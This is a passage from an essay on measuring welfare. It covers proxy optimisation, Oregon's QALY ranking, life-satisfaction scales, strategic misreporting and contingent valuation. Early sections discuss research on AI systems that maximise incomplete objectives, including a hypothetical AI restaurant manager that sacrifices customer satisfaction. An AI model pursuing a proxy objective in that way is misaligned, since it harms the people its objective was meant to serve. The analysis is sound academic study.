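A planner's figures can have no random error and still omit something people care about. Suppose she divides 10 units of resources between people's health, h, and their companionship, s, so that h + s = 10, and everyone's welfare is ln h + ln s. She can measure health exactly but has no figures for companionship, so she maximises ln h. At the start, h = 1 and s = 9.

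| Health | Companionship | Measure | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first, the planner's moves raise welfare. Moving resources from companionship to health adds welfare at a rate of 1/h and removes it at a rate of 1/s, so the move helps as long as people have more companionship than health. After (5, 5), every move lowers welfare while the measure keeps rising. At (9, 1), welfare is back where it started. The last step in the table raises the measure by about 0.01 and lowers welfare by 2.29.

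As with earnings and tiredness in the previous section, a pilot scheme wouldn't have warned her, because at first welfare rises along with the measure.

### Where the unmeasured goods end up

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Their paper is about a person who gives an AI system an incomplete objective, but the mathematics applies equally to a planner with an incomplete survey. Welfare increases with each of L attributes, while the measure includes only J of them and increases with each of those. Every attribute has a minimum. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so giving up a little of one attribute always frees resources for a little more of another. Under these conditions, if optimisation settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum in that state.

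The final state has no companionship above the minimum. If any were left, the optimiser could raise the measure by giving it up and using the resources for more health.

The theorem shows where the resources go, but not whether the result is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it "may not even be suboptimal". If welfare were h + s/2, for example, the best choice would be to put all 10 units into health, which is what a planner who left companionship out of the measure would do.

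The result also depends on the assumption about resources. If lonely people fall ill more often, eliminating companionship no longer produces the most health. A health planner would then fund some companionship for its health benefits, though probably less than people want for its own sake. An omitted good is most at risk when it competes with the measured goods for resources and does not help produce those goods.

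Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, any state far enough away must either exceed the available resources or have very low welfare. Formally, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states with at least that much welfare must be compact. Then, for any level of welfare, maximising the measure eventually pushes welfare below that level if the minimum of some unmeasured attribute is low enough.

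That proviso is important. In the two-good example, suppose the law guarantees everyone at least 2 units of companionship. The planner then stops at (8, 2), where welfare is 2.77, up from 2.20 at the start. If the guaranteed minimum is 0.01, welfare ends at −2.30, and if it is 0.0001, at −6.91. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the second theorem shows that maximising the measure would be disastrous if the minimum were low, but the minimum might not be low. He also objects that the compactness condition rules out any limit on how bad things can get. A measure can do harm even if there is such a limit.

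Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Together with the first theorem, this implies that a planner who maximises the measure will end up with less welfare than she started with. In the two-good example, the condition holds when the minimum is 0.01 and fails when it is 2. Actual Balance also assumes much less about the welfare figures than compactness does, because only the order of the states matters.

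Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it states that a world without the unmeasured good would be worse than ours. But it turns a question about the shape of a utility function into one that people can answer. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. Most academics would say that the department's research would be worse than it is now if its papers had no significance at all, however many it published. That is enough to show that maximising the count would eventually make things worse, though this could take a long time, because neither theorem gives a rate.

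Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16. If the designers maximise only revenue and engagement, welfare can rise as high as 20, with all four at 5. But if no attribute can go below zero, the first two end at about 7.07 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that in their own version every choice of two attributes eventually leaves the designers worse off.

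### Counting everything, with the wrong weights

The obvious remedy is to include every good in the measure, even if the planner has to guess its weight. Suppose she includes companionship but gives it the wrong weight. If she maximises v ln h + (1 − v) ln s, where h is health, s is companionship and the correct value of v is 0.5, she puts 10v units into health.

| Weight on health | Health | Companionship | Welfare | Loss |
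|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | no lower limit | no upper limit |

A moderate error in the weights causes little loss. Someone who mistakenly thinks health matters one and a half times as much as companionship loses only 0.04. Even a weight of 0.01 on companionship prevents the worst losses, but the loss grows without limit as the weight falls to zero. On these assumptions, it is much better to include a good with a rough weight than to leave it out.

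This result depends largely on the logarithms, which make the first units of each good extremely valuable, so any measure that includes both goods will keep some of both. If welfare is instead linear, say 2h + s, and the planner maximises h + 2s, she puts everything into companionship and gets a welfare of 10 when she could have had 20.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how bad the outcome can be when the measure being optimised increases with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They call a state an optimising state if nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. When the set of possible states is bounded, optimising some measure of this kind drives welfare down to a given level η or below if and only if welfare is that low in at least one optimising state.

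In the two-good example, every way of using all 10 units is an optimising state, including (9.99, 0.01). A planner who gives health 999 times the weight of companionship will choose that state, although her measure includes both goods. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some measures that increase with both, the system would serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

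Under another test, a measure passes if it agrees closely with welfare in nearly all states. If the states form a continuous range, then however strict the test is, some measure passes it and still leads to the worst possible outcome when maximised. One such measure is the true welfare function with a spike added at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score. The spike can be so narrow that sampling hardly ever finds it.

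These theorems show that such measures exist, but Cross and colleagues state that they don't show how likely anyone is to end up with one. A spike at exactly the worst state would be strange to produce by accident, and few people would weight health at 999 to 1. A weight of zero is ordinary, though, since every unmeasured good gets one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophe is the normal result when a sufficiently capable AI system maximises a fixed objective about outcomes, but their argument depends on its own conditions, including an enormous variety of possible outcomes.

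### Oregon's list

Health services have long had to choose what to measure, and many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Analysts give each state of health a weight, usually between 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, and multiply it by the number of years a person spends in that state. A treatment that raises somebody from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years produces 2 QALYs. A health service that wants the largest total from a fixed budget should first fund the treatments that cost least per QALY.

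The state of Oregon tried this with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, trace the plan to the case of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old who needed a bone marrow transplant that the state no longer covered and who died in December 1987. John Kitzhaber, a state senator who had worked as an emergency doctor, argued that transplants should concern the state less than the thousands of poor residents without access to even basic care. Oregon would insure more people but pay for fewer treatments. A commission of eleven, including five physicians, would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how much of the list to fund.

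The first list became public in May 1990. To rank a treatment, the commission estimated how much it improved a patient's quality of life, multiplied that by how long the benefit lasted, and divided the cost by the result. David Hadorn, a physician who wrote about the list in 1991, gave figures for two treatments ranked next to each other.

| Treatment | Gain in quality of life | Years | QALYs | Cost | Cost per QALY |
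|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental cap for exposed pulp | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $38 | about $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | 34 | $4,015 | about $118 |

An ectopic pregnancy develops outside the womb and can kill the woman if untreated. Surgery for appendicitis also ranked close to dental caps. A writer for The American Prospect, a magazine that opposed the plan, complained that treatment for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked far above treatment for cystic fibrosis, that care for AIDS patients was at the bottom, and that childhood immunisations weren't on the list at all.

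The commission never sent this list to the legislature. It found the rankings counterintuitive and stopped using cost-effectiveness as their only basis, according to *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001). (Baron and Ubel say the list had 709 entries, while Perry and Hotze say about 2,000. The smaller number probably belongs to the revised list.) The commission sorted treatments into broad categories and ranked the categories, with care for life-threatening conditions near the top and minor or self-limiting conditions near the bottom. It then moved individual treatments "by hand" where the result still seemed wrong, and began reviewing the list every two years. In 1995 the legislature funded the first 581 of 745 items, 27 fewer than before.

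### Bad figures or a bad sum

One explanation is that the figures were wrong. David Eddy, a physician who specialised in evaluating medical evidence, argued in 1991 that Oregon hadn't given cost-effectiveness analysis a fair test, because its estimates of costs and benefits and its definitions of treatments were faulty. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and her colleagues compared Oregon's ranking with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a rank correlation of −0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match and about 0 a random order. Published estimates also have errors and cover only some treatments, but if both rankings had been even roughly right, the correlation should have been clearly positive. Oregon also left out childhood immunisations, which is very unlikely to have been a considered judgement about their value.

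The dental cap shows how much a small error matters. A gain of 0.08 means that an exposed nerve in a tooth removes 8% of the difference between full health and death. If the real figure is 0.02, a cap costs $476 per QALY and drops well below the surgery in the ranking. Baron and Ubel give a reason to suspect such errors. In an earlier study, people rated life with a small hand cyst that hurt about once a month at 92 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). That makes the cyst 8% as bad as death too, which is hard to believe. People seem to exaggerate small departures from normal health, and a list built from their answers will favour minor treatments.

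Hadorn argued that the public rejects the sum itself. He appealed to the "rule of rescue", the strong duty people feel to save someone whose life is in danger when they can. For the price of one operation, Oregon could buy about 105 dental caps, which together yield roughly the same 34 QALYs. Better figures would change the number of caps needed, but some number would always match the operation's benefit. If a cap adds 0.02 QALYs a year, that number is about 426.

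The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a well-known example of this kind. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him now, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, whether a million people are watching or a billion, because he thinks we should compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious.

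A defender of adding up benefits can reply that people accept such trades all the time. They drive to the cinema even though a few of them die on the way. If each person in Oregon has a one in 100,000 chance of needing some operation and a good chance of needing a dental cap, everyone might reasonably prefer an insurance policy that covers the cap instead of the operation. This is a good reply when people choose before they know what will happen to them, but it is less convincing for someone who already has appendicitis when the state applies the list.

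Anybody who refuses to add small benefits at all also faces a problem. It seems better to save a thousand people from losing both legs than to save one person from death, and better to save a million people from losing one leg than to save that thousand from losing two. If we keep moving to a slightly smaller harm and a much larger number of people, we eventually conclude that it is better to prevent a great many toothaches than one death. Scanlon's supporters have to say which step is wrong, or deny that the steps together imply the conclusion. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off doesn't avoid the problem, because it only raises the number of toothaches needed to outweigh the death.

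As a third explanation, Baron and Ubel suggest that people judge a ranking differently from its parts. When people choose between options, they concentrate on whichever feature seems most important, and in health that is the benefit to each patient. They pay less attention to the cost, and perhaps to how many patients the money would treat. In an earlier study, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. But when researchers asked similar people how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be as good as the cheap one, most answers were above 100.

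To test this, Baron and Ubel asked 70 volunteers on the web to rate 16 treatments for how much good they did, taking cost into account. Each volunteer then saw a ranking based only on their own ratings and could say which treatments were too high or too low. Two-thirds wanted changes, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. Distrust of other people's data can't explain this, since the ranking used none. In other experiments, people made person trade-offs between cures and saved lives. Those answers should already include any special concern for rescue, but people still wanted to move expensive treatments up. The effect was small, with an average correlation of only 0.11 in the first experiment between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up. In a second experiment, volunteers wanted fewer changes if they had first considered whether each treatment did more or less than half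 as much good as preventing a death, which suggests that distorted ratings were part of the problem.

Oregon's experience is weak evidence against maximising total health. The figures were too poor to show how people would react to an accurate list, and some of the reaction may have been based on a mistake about costs. But Hadorn's objection doesn't depend on what happened in Oregon. A correct list would still let enough small benefits outweigh a life, and people who agree with Scanlon would have reason to reject it.

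None of these explanations deals with the good that Oregon left out. The writer in The American Prospect pointed out that people also expect a health system to look after patients who won't get better, which is why Medicaid spends so much on nursing homes. Such care may add few or no QALYs and uses resources that could cure somebody else, so a state that bought only the cheapest QALYs would spend very little on it. The writer also thought that nobody can compare relieving suffering with restoring a lost ability, but a state with a limited budget has to compare them somehow, even if it never writes down a number.

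### Adding up life satisfaction

A planner can ask people how their lives are going overall, instead of listing the goods in a person's life and guessing their weights. Surveys commonly ask for life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Somebody who values companionship can account for it in her answer even if the planner hasn't thought of it. Since 2021 the British Treasury has had guidance on appraising policies this way. The unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, so raising a thousand people from 6 to 7 for two years is worth 2,000 WELLBYs.

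Adding WELLBYs requires strong assumptions. A step from 2 to 3 has to be worth as much as a step from 8 to 9, and a point for one person has to be worth as much as a point for another. To compare saving lives with improving them, the planner also needs to know which score is equivalent to being dead. A year of life at 8 is worth 8 WELLBYs if that score is 0, but only 6 if it is 2.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that which group has the higher average welfare can depend on how much welfare separates one survey answer from the next. Suppose everybody in Northtown answers 6, while in Southtown half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. Northtown has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But the answers may only show the order of people's welfare, not the size of the gaps. If a person who answers 8 really has a welfare of 10, while 3 and 6 are accurate, Southtown has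 the higher average, 6.5 against 6. The ranking reverses even though everyone uses the scale in the same way and higher answers still mean better lives.

Their general result uses a common statistical model in which the answers reflect an underlying level of happiness that follows a normal distribution in each group. If the two groups differ at all in how spread out they are, some other reading of the scale reverses the order of their averages. Say that happiness x has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in Northtown, and a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2 in Southtown. Now let welfare be e^(cx), with c positive, which stretches the top of the scale. The average for a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

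exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

so the wider spread helps Southtown more as c increases. Southtown overtakes Northtown once c is above 1/3. If the group with the higher average also had the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale would reverse the order instead. Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known areas of happiness research and were able to reverse the standard results in all of them.

The usual reply is that many of these readings are too extreme to take seriously. In the example, c must be above 1/3, which makes the step from 9 to 10 worth more than 20 times the step from 0 to 1. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in 2020 that most reversals of the standard findings are impossible or require people to use the scale very unevenly. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that the lower people rate their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they are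 to leave, and that the relationship is nearly linear. This is some evidence that the steps are roughly equal, but only if the chance of leaving is proportional to how bad things are.

These replies help most when the gap between two options is large, because a slight unevenness in the steps can change the winner when the gap is small.

People may also use the scale differently from each other. If Ruth always answers one point higher than Sam would for the same life, the gain from a policy is unaffected, because the extra point is there both before and after. A compressed scale is a more serious problem. Suppose Ruth's answers run from 2 to 8 and Sam's run from 4 to 6 over the same range of lives. Each of Sam's points is then worth three of Ruth's. A policy that raises Ruth by one point and lowers Sam by one leaves the measured total unchanged, but in Ruth's units it is a loss of 2. The same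 problem arises in scaling utilities, but it is easier to overlook in a survey because everyone is given the same labels.

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure these differences in 2023. They gave about 3,350 people online calibration questions that had the same correct answers for everyone, so any differences in the answers had to come from how people used the scale. They found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to characteristics such as age and income. Adjusting for the differences in scale use changed some of the results about well-being. A planner could use such questions to correct her totals, but she would have to assume that people use a scale in much the same way when rating their own lives as when answering the calibration questions.

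## When the total is built from what people say they want

Calibration questions can show that Ruth and Sam use a scale differently, but they can't stop either of them from lying. A planner who adds up what people say they want assumes that they report their preferences correctly and that satisfying those preferences makes their lives go better. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Someone may lie about how much she wants a house that would suit her, or honestly report wanting one that will make her miserable.

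### A lie that pays

In the three-person table from the first section, let A's true value for Z be 18.

| Option | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Y | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Z | 18 | −1 | −2 | 15 |

If everyone is honest, Y wins and A gets 9. If A reports 20 for Z, Z's measured total rises to 17, so Z wins and A gets 18. A's welfare doubles, but B and C lose 5 each, so total welfare falls by 1. Any report above 19 would have the same effect.

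A can still gain by lying if the planner rescales everyone's figures to run from 0 to 1. On A's true figures, the rescaled totals are 2.00 for X, 1.86 for Y and 1.00 for Z, so X wins and A gets 5. If A claims to like Y as much as Z, Y's total rises to 2.55, so Y wins and A gets 9. This lie raises total welfare from 15 to 16, so misreporting isn't always harmful. But a planner can't rely on people to lie only when it raises the total.

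Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a cleverer rule can't solve the problem in general. Their result covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, where at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one person gets their favourite of those options whatever the others report. Gibbard's proof also covers procedures in which people submit numbers, so adding utilities instead of counting votes doesn't avoid the result.

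The theorem shows only that somebody can gain by lying in at least one possible situation, not how often this happens or whether the person will recognise the opportunity. Under the 0-to-1 rule, A needs a rough idea of how B and C will answer, because overstating A's liking for Y could otherwise make Y beat Z, which A really prefers. Under the plain sum, A doesn't need to know anything about the others, because reporting an enormous figure for Z can only help.

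Honesty is also safe under some rules that fall outside the theorem's conditions. With only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Honesty can also be safe with more options if they lie along a line and everyone likes them less the further they are from their own favourite. Suppose three people's favourite tax rates are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the planner picks the median, 20%. If the third person claims to want 90%, the median is still 20%. If the planner used the average instead, the same lie would move the rate from about 23% to 40%, the third person's favourite. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, which a utilitarian wants to know. A planner can also make honesty safe by picking one person at random and giving them their favourite, but the result may be terrible for everyone else.

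### Charging people for their influence

If people can pay money, a planner can still maximise the sum of reported preferences while making it in each person's interest to report honestly. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes everyone else.

Without A, the best option for B and C is X, which gives them a total of 10, compared with 7 under Y and −3 under Z. A pays the difference, which is 3 if Y wins and 13 if Z wins. A therefore ends up with 9 − 3 = 6 by being honest and 18 − 13 = 5 by lying.

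This works because A's payment aligns A's interest with the total. Whichever option wins, A ends up with A's own value for it, plus the others' total value for it, minus 10. A can't change the 10, so A does best when the option with the largest total wins, and honest reporting makes it win. The same argument applies to B and C.

B and C have to pay as well. Without B, Z would have won and given A and C a total of 16. Y gives them 12, so B pays the difference of 4. C pays 4 by the same calculation. The three payments come to 11 units, and the planner can't refund each person's payment, because they would then have no reason to be honest. If the money leaves the group, the three of them keep only 5 of Y's 16 units. They would have had 15 if somebody had imposed X without asking anyone. The problem is usually less serious in a large population, where most people don't change the result and so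 pay nothing.

The mechanism also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Suppose A is rich and loses only half a unit of welfare for each unit of money paid. A will then honestly report money values twice as high, at 10, 18 and 36. Z wins with 33, ahead of Y with 25, although Y still produces more welfare. A pays 13, which lowers A's welfare by only 6.5 units. Everyone has told the truth, but the planner has chosen the option with the highest total willingness to pay instead of the highest total welfare. A poor person may not be able to pay at all.

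Finally, it assumes that people don't collude. If B and C agree to report 25 each for X instead of 5, X wins. Neither pays anything, because the other's false report alone would have made X win. B's result after payments rises from 0 to 5 and C's from −1 to 5.

### Honest answers about birds

People who don't know how much an option is worth to them can't gain by lying, but they may not be able to give a correct answer either. Economists often want to value things that nobody buys, such as a wilderness that a person would pay to protect without ever planning to visit it (Carson 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). What people buy doesn't generally reveal such a value, so researchers describe a policy and ask people what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation.

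A great deal of money came to depend on contingent valuation after March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The State of Alaska commissioned a survey using the method for its legal action against Exxon, and Exxon paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method.

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people would pay more to save more birds. The researchers recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta and told them about ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl die, and about a new regulation that would require covers over the ponds. Each person filled in one of three questionnaires, which differed only in the number of deaths the covers would prevent each year.

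| Deaths prevented a year | Answers used | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

People offered about the same amount for a hundred times as many birds. The answers varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real difference of $20. Desvousges and colleagues also discarded 29% of the questionnaires, mostly because people didn't name an amount. These problems probably didn't hide anything close to a hundredfold difference. But standard theory doesn't predict one that large, because people may care less about each additional bird. The economist Michael Hanemann, who defends the method, made a better objection in 1994 when he pointed out that the questionnaires also described the deaths as a share of the region's waterfowl, as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone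 who noticed those phrases could reasonably have thought that the three policies were nearly the same.

Exxon had an obvious interest in the result, although members of the team say the company didn't influence the work. William Desvousges later recalled expecting the method to pass such a simple test.

A second experiment, with 1,607 people, found that they would pay no more to reduce the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone. When the researchers asked people whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but when they asked people to name an amount, only 3% named $1,000 or more. At least one of those figures must be badly wrong, and probably both are.

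People also tend to promise more than they pay. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues, Kevin Boyle, a member of the original team, cites a review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical offers with real cash payments. The median overstatement was 35%. The errors seem smaller for familiar things. One early study found no significant difference for strawberries, and another found overstatements of 0, 25 and 33% in three experiments with deer-hunting permits. If people overstated the value of every surveyed option by 35%, the ranking of those options wouldn't change. But a planner would approve policies that cost more than people are really willing to pay, and she would favour options valued by survey over ones valued from actual purchases.

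Insensitivity to quantity also makes the total depend on how the planner divides the question. One programme that saves 200,000 birds is worth $88 to the average person in the survey. A hundred programmes that save 2,000 birds each would be worth $8,000 if she asked about each one separately and added up the answers. Someone who has already paid for ten programmes may offer less for the eleventh, so she should ask about each programme as an addition to the earlier ones. Economists still disagree about whether the answers add up properly even then. Whitehead (2024) continues a dispute with Desvousges and two co-authors that had already lasted several years.

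Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, concludes that the method is "hopeless". He thinks that people often have no stable preferences about such things and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". If he is right, there was no preference for the planner to measure, even inaccurately. According to the OECD, he would rather have no number than one from contingent valuation, and would have experts set the values. He isn't a neutral party, since Desvousges and colleagues thank him as one of the researchers who worked for Exxon.

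Defenders reply that in most studies people offer more for larger quantities. Boyle points out that each person in the bird study saw only one quantity, whereas shoppers can compare alternatives side by side. People who see several alternatives in a survey also respond more to quantity, though they may also exaggerate more about what they would pay. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* (the handbook chapter) adds that many of the method's supposed anomalies fit standard theory, and that others also appear in people's real choices. In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) claim only that the dispute remains open.

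These replies give good reason to think that the answers contain some information. The replies are less helpful to a planner who adds up the answers and chooses the largest total, because she needs the amounts to be roughly right, not just higher for better policies. But if she takes Hausman's advice and enters no number for birds, she will treat them as worthless when she maximises the total, which is also a mistake if anyone cares about them.

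People who know what they want may still say something else because of who might be listening. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. A planner can reduce it by asking each person to toss a coin secretly, say yes on heads, and answer truthfully on tails, so that nobody can tell whether a particular yes is truthful. If 60% say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 percentage points. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share of yeses is about 20%. This estimate is noisier than an ordinary survey's would be if everyone were honest, and the method works only if people trust it.

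### Wishes about other people's lives

Suppose everybody now knows their preferences and reports them truthfully. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines strongly wanting a very sick stranger to recover, and never learning that the stranger did. A simple desire theory counts the recovery as a benefit to Parfit, just as it counts the emigrated son's prosperity as a benefit to the mother in the first section, who never knew of it. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

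The error is small with one well-wisher, but it can change the decision when a planner adds up the wishes of many. Suppose she has enough of a drug to cure either one patient who has appeared on television or five who haven't, and a cure is worth 100 to any patient. 10,000 viewers each want the famous patient to recover, though most of them will never find out what happened. If the planner adds 0.1 for each viewer, curing the famous patient scores 1,100 and curing the other five scores 500.

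Parfit considers counting only people's desires about their own lives. This excludes his wish for the stranger to recover, but it is hard to say which other desires count. Suppose he is in exile and can't contact his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this theory implies that his life is no worse for it, however much he wanted them to do well. But if their lives fail because of mistakes he made in raising them, his own life has gone worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent. A survey that asks parents how much they want their children to do well can't separate that desire from the desire to be a successful parent.

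Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued in the 1970s that utilitarians should leave out external preferences, his term for preferences about the goods and opportunities that other people get. In his example, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and another 20 never swim but admire athletes and want them to have a pool. If each preference counts for 1, the theatre wins by 50 to 40 without the admirers, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 when they are included. Dworkin called this double counting because a swimmer benefits from both her own preference and that of somebody who wants her to succeed.

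H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that the planner counts nobody twice. Each admirer has one preference, and leaving the admirers out would mean ignoring 20 people. Hart is right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin's worry doesn't depend on it. When external preferences count, how much a person gets depends partly on how other people feel about them. If the 20 had despised actors instead of admiring athletes, the pool would still have won, and the theatregoers would have lost because of other people's contempt.

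Economists usually leave such preferences out too. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that counting them would make the allocation of resources depend on how much goodwill and ill will the population happens to have. Manski thinks economists should use the preferences people actually have. He points out that the concept of utility doesn't restrict what people may want. Some want more equality, some want more inequality in directions they favour, and some want to discriminate against certain groups, and a utilitarian planner could count all of these preferences.

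This is a fair complaint against economists who claim to respect people's preferences and then assume that everyone is selfish. But a planner who takes his advice needs to know what people want for each other, and Manski shows that she often can't learn this by watching them. Under certain conditions, chiefly that no individual's choices noticeably affect the overall distribution, rational egalitarians will work and spend exactly as if they cared only about themselves. Their concern for equality would show only if they could choose the policy. The planner therefore has to ask them, and then faces the problems of lying and guesswork again.

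### Leaving out malice

Some preferences about other people are malicious. Parfit describes a person who knows all the alternatives and would most like a life of causing other people as much pain as he can without getting caught. A sum can also give weight to much milder malice. If a man loses 100 from suffering, and 10,000 people who hate him each gain 0.02 from knowing about it, his suffering raises the total by 100.

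Harsanyi refused to count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians respect people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. This seems a good reason for a utilitarian to exclude malice, but the figures it excludes may have been accurate. If the 10,000 people enjoy the man's suffering, a hedonist has to agree that their lives contain more pleasure because of it, so excluding that pleasure changes which welfare counts. By contrast, many of the viewers who wanted a patient to recover gained nothing, so removing their wishes can make the total a better measure of welfare.

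A planner who excludes malice can also end up choosing something that nobody wants. Suppose two neighbours each get 10 units of welfare from their gardens. A new rule would reduce this to 9 each, but they hate each other so much that each values the other's loss at 2 units. With malice included, each gets 11 under the rule, so both prefer it. A planner who leaves malice out compares 9 each with 10 each and rejects the rule. She is probably right, but she has gone against a unanimous preference, which the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's own theorem forbids. Harsanyi can avoid the contradiction by applying the theorem only to the preferences that remain after filtering, but then the total counts only the preferences the planner approves of, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones those should be.

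She also has to know people's motives. One person wants higher taxes on the rich because he envies them, and another because she thinks their wealth is unjust, but they may give identical answers in a survey. Harsanyi's filter would remove his preference and keep hers, so he has an incentive to describe his envy as a concern for justice. Dworkin's filter removes both, which avoids the question of motive but also discards her views about fairness. Harsanyi's filter also doesn't help the five patients who haven't been on television, because it removes ill will but keeps goodwill.

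The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended filtering in 1986 under the name "laundering preferences". In his terms, laundering filters what goes into the calculation, while rights filter its output by blocking certain outcomes whatever the total. When it comes to who should do the laundering, he argued that people do much of it themselves. They have more than one set of preferences, and when they have to defend a policy in public they tend to draw on the ones that other people could accept.

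This is more attractive than having an official decide whose wishes are respectable. It also fits Harsanyi's aim, since a malicious wish that nobody dares to state won't enter the sum. But social pressure suppresses unpopular wishes whether or not they are malicious. In a town that despises a religious minority, members of the minority may keep quiet about wanting a place of worship, while their neighbours freely say they don't want one built. Laundering also can't replace rights, because many small, harmless benefits can still outweigh the harm to an innocent person, as the World Cup viewers' benefits outweighed the harm to Jones in the previous section.

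### What people would want if they knew more

Many preferences that are neither malicious nor about anybody else still rest on a mistake. Perhaps A values Z at 18 only because A thinks it includes a new railway station, and would value it at 12 after reading the plans. On an informed-preference view, the planner should enter 12, and Z's total falls to 9. Harsanyi took a similar view and called informed preferences a person's true preferences.

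This filter is the easiest to defend as respect for what people want. A wanted the station, and the planner who enters 12 keeps A's aims and corrects only A's mistaken belief. The filter is harder to defend when learning the facts would change the person as well as the belief. Somebody who knew everything about a city wouldn't want a guidebook, but a guidebook is still useful to a tourist. Peter Railton's solution is to ask what a fully informed version of the tourist would want for the tourist as she actually is. This gives the right answer about guidebooks, but the informed version is hypothetical, so nobody can ask her.

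More information may not improve a person's aims either. Parfit's tormentor already knows all the alternatives. So does the man in the philosopher John Rawls's example, who could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Parfit points out that people often quote Henry Sidgwick's definition of a person's good as what he would want if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined every consequence, but seldom notice that Sidgwick went on to reject it. Sidgwick thought desires also had to be "in harmony with reason". Anyone who adds that condition needs a view about which desires are reasonable. That view may well be a good one, but she can no longer claim to be reporting only what the person wants.

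### What the planner would have to know

Even a planner who wants only to correct factual mistakes has to know who is making them and how much harm they do. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, study a utilitarian who can either let people choose for themselves or require everyone to take the same option. They assume that each person has settled preferences but may fail to choose what best satisfies them. The welfare lost by letting people choose is then an average, across the population, of

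(how much worse an option is for a person) × (the chance that she chooses it).

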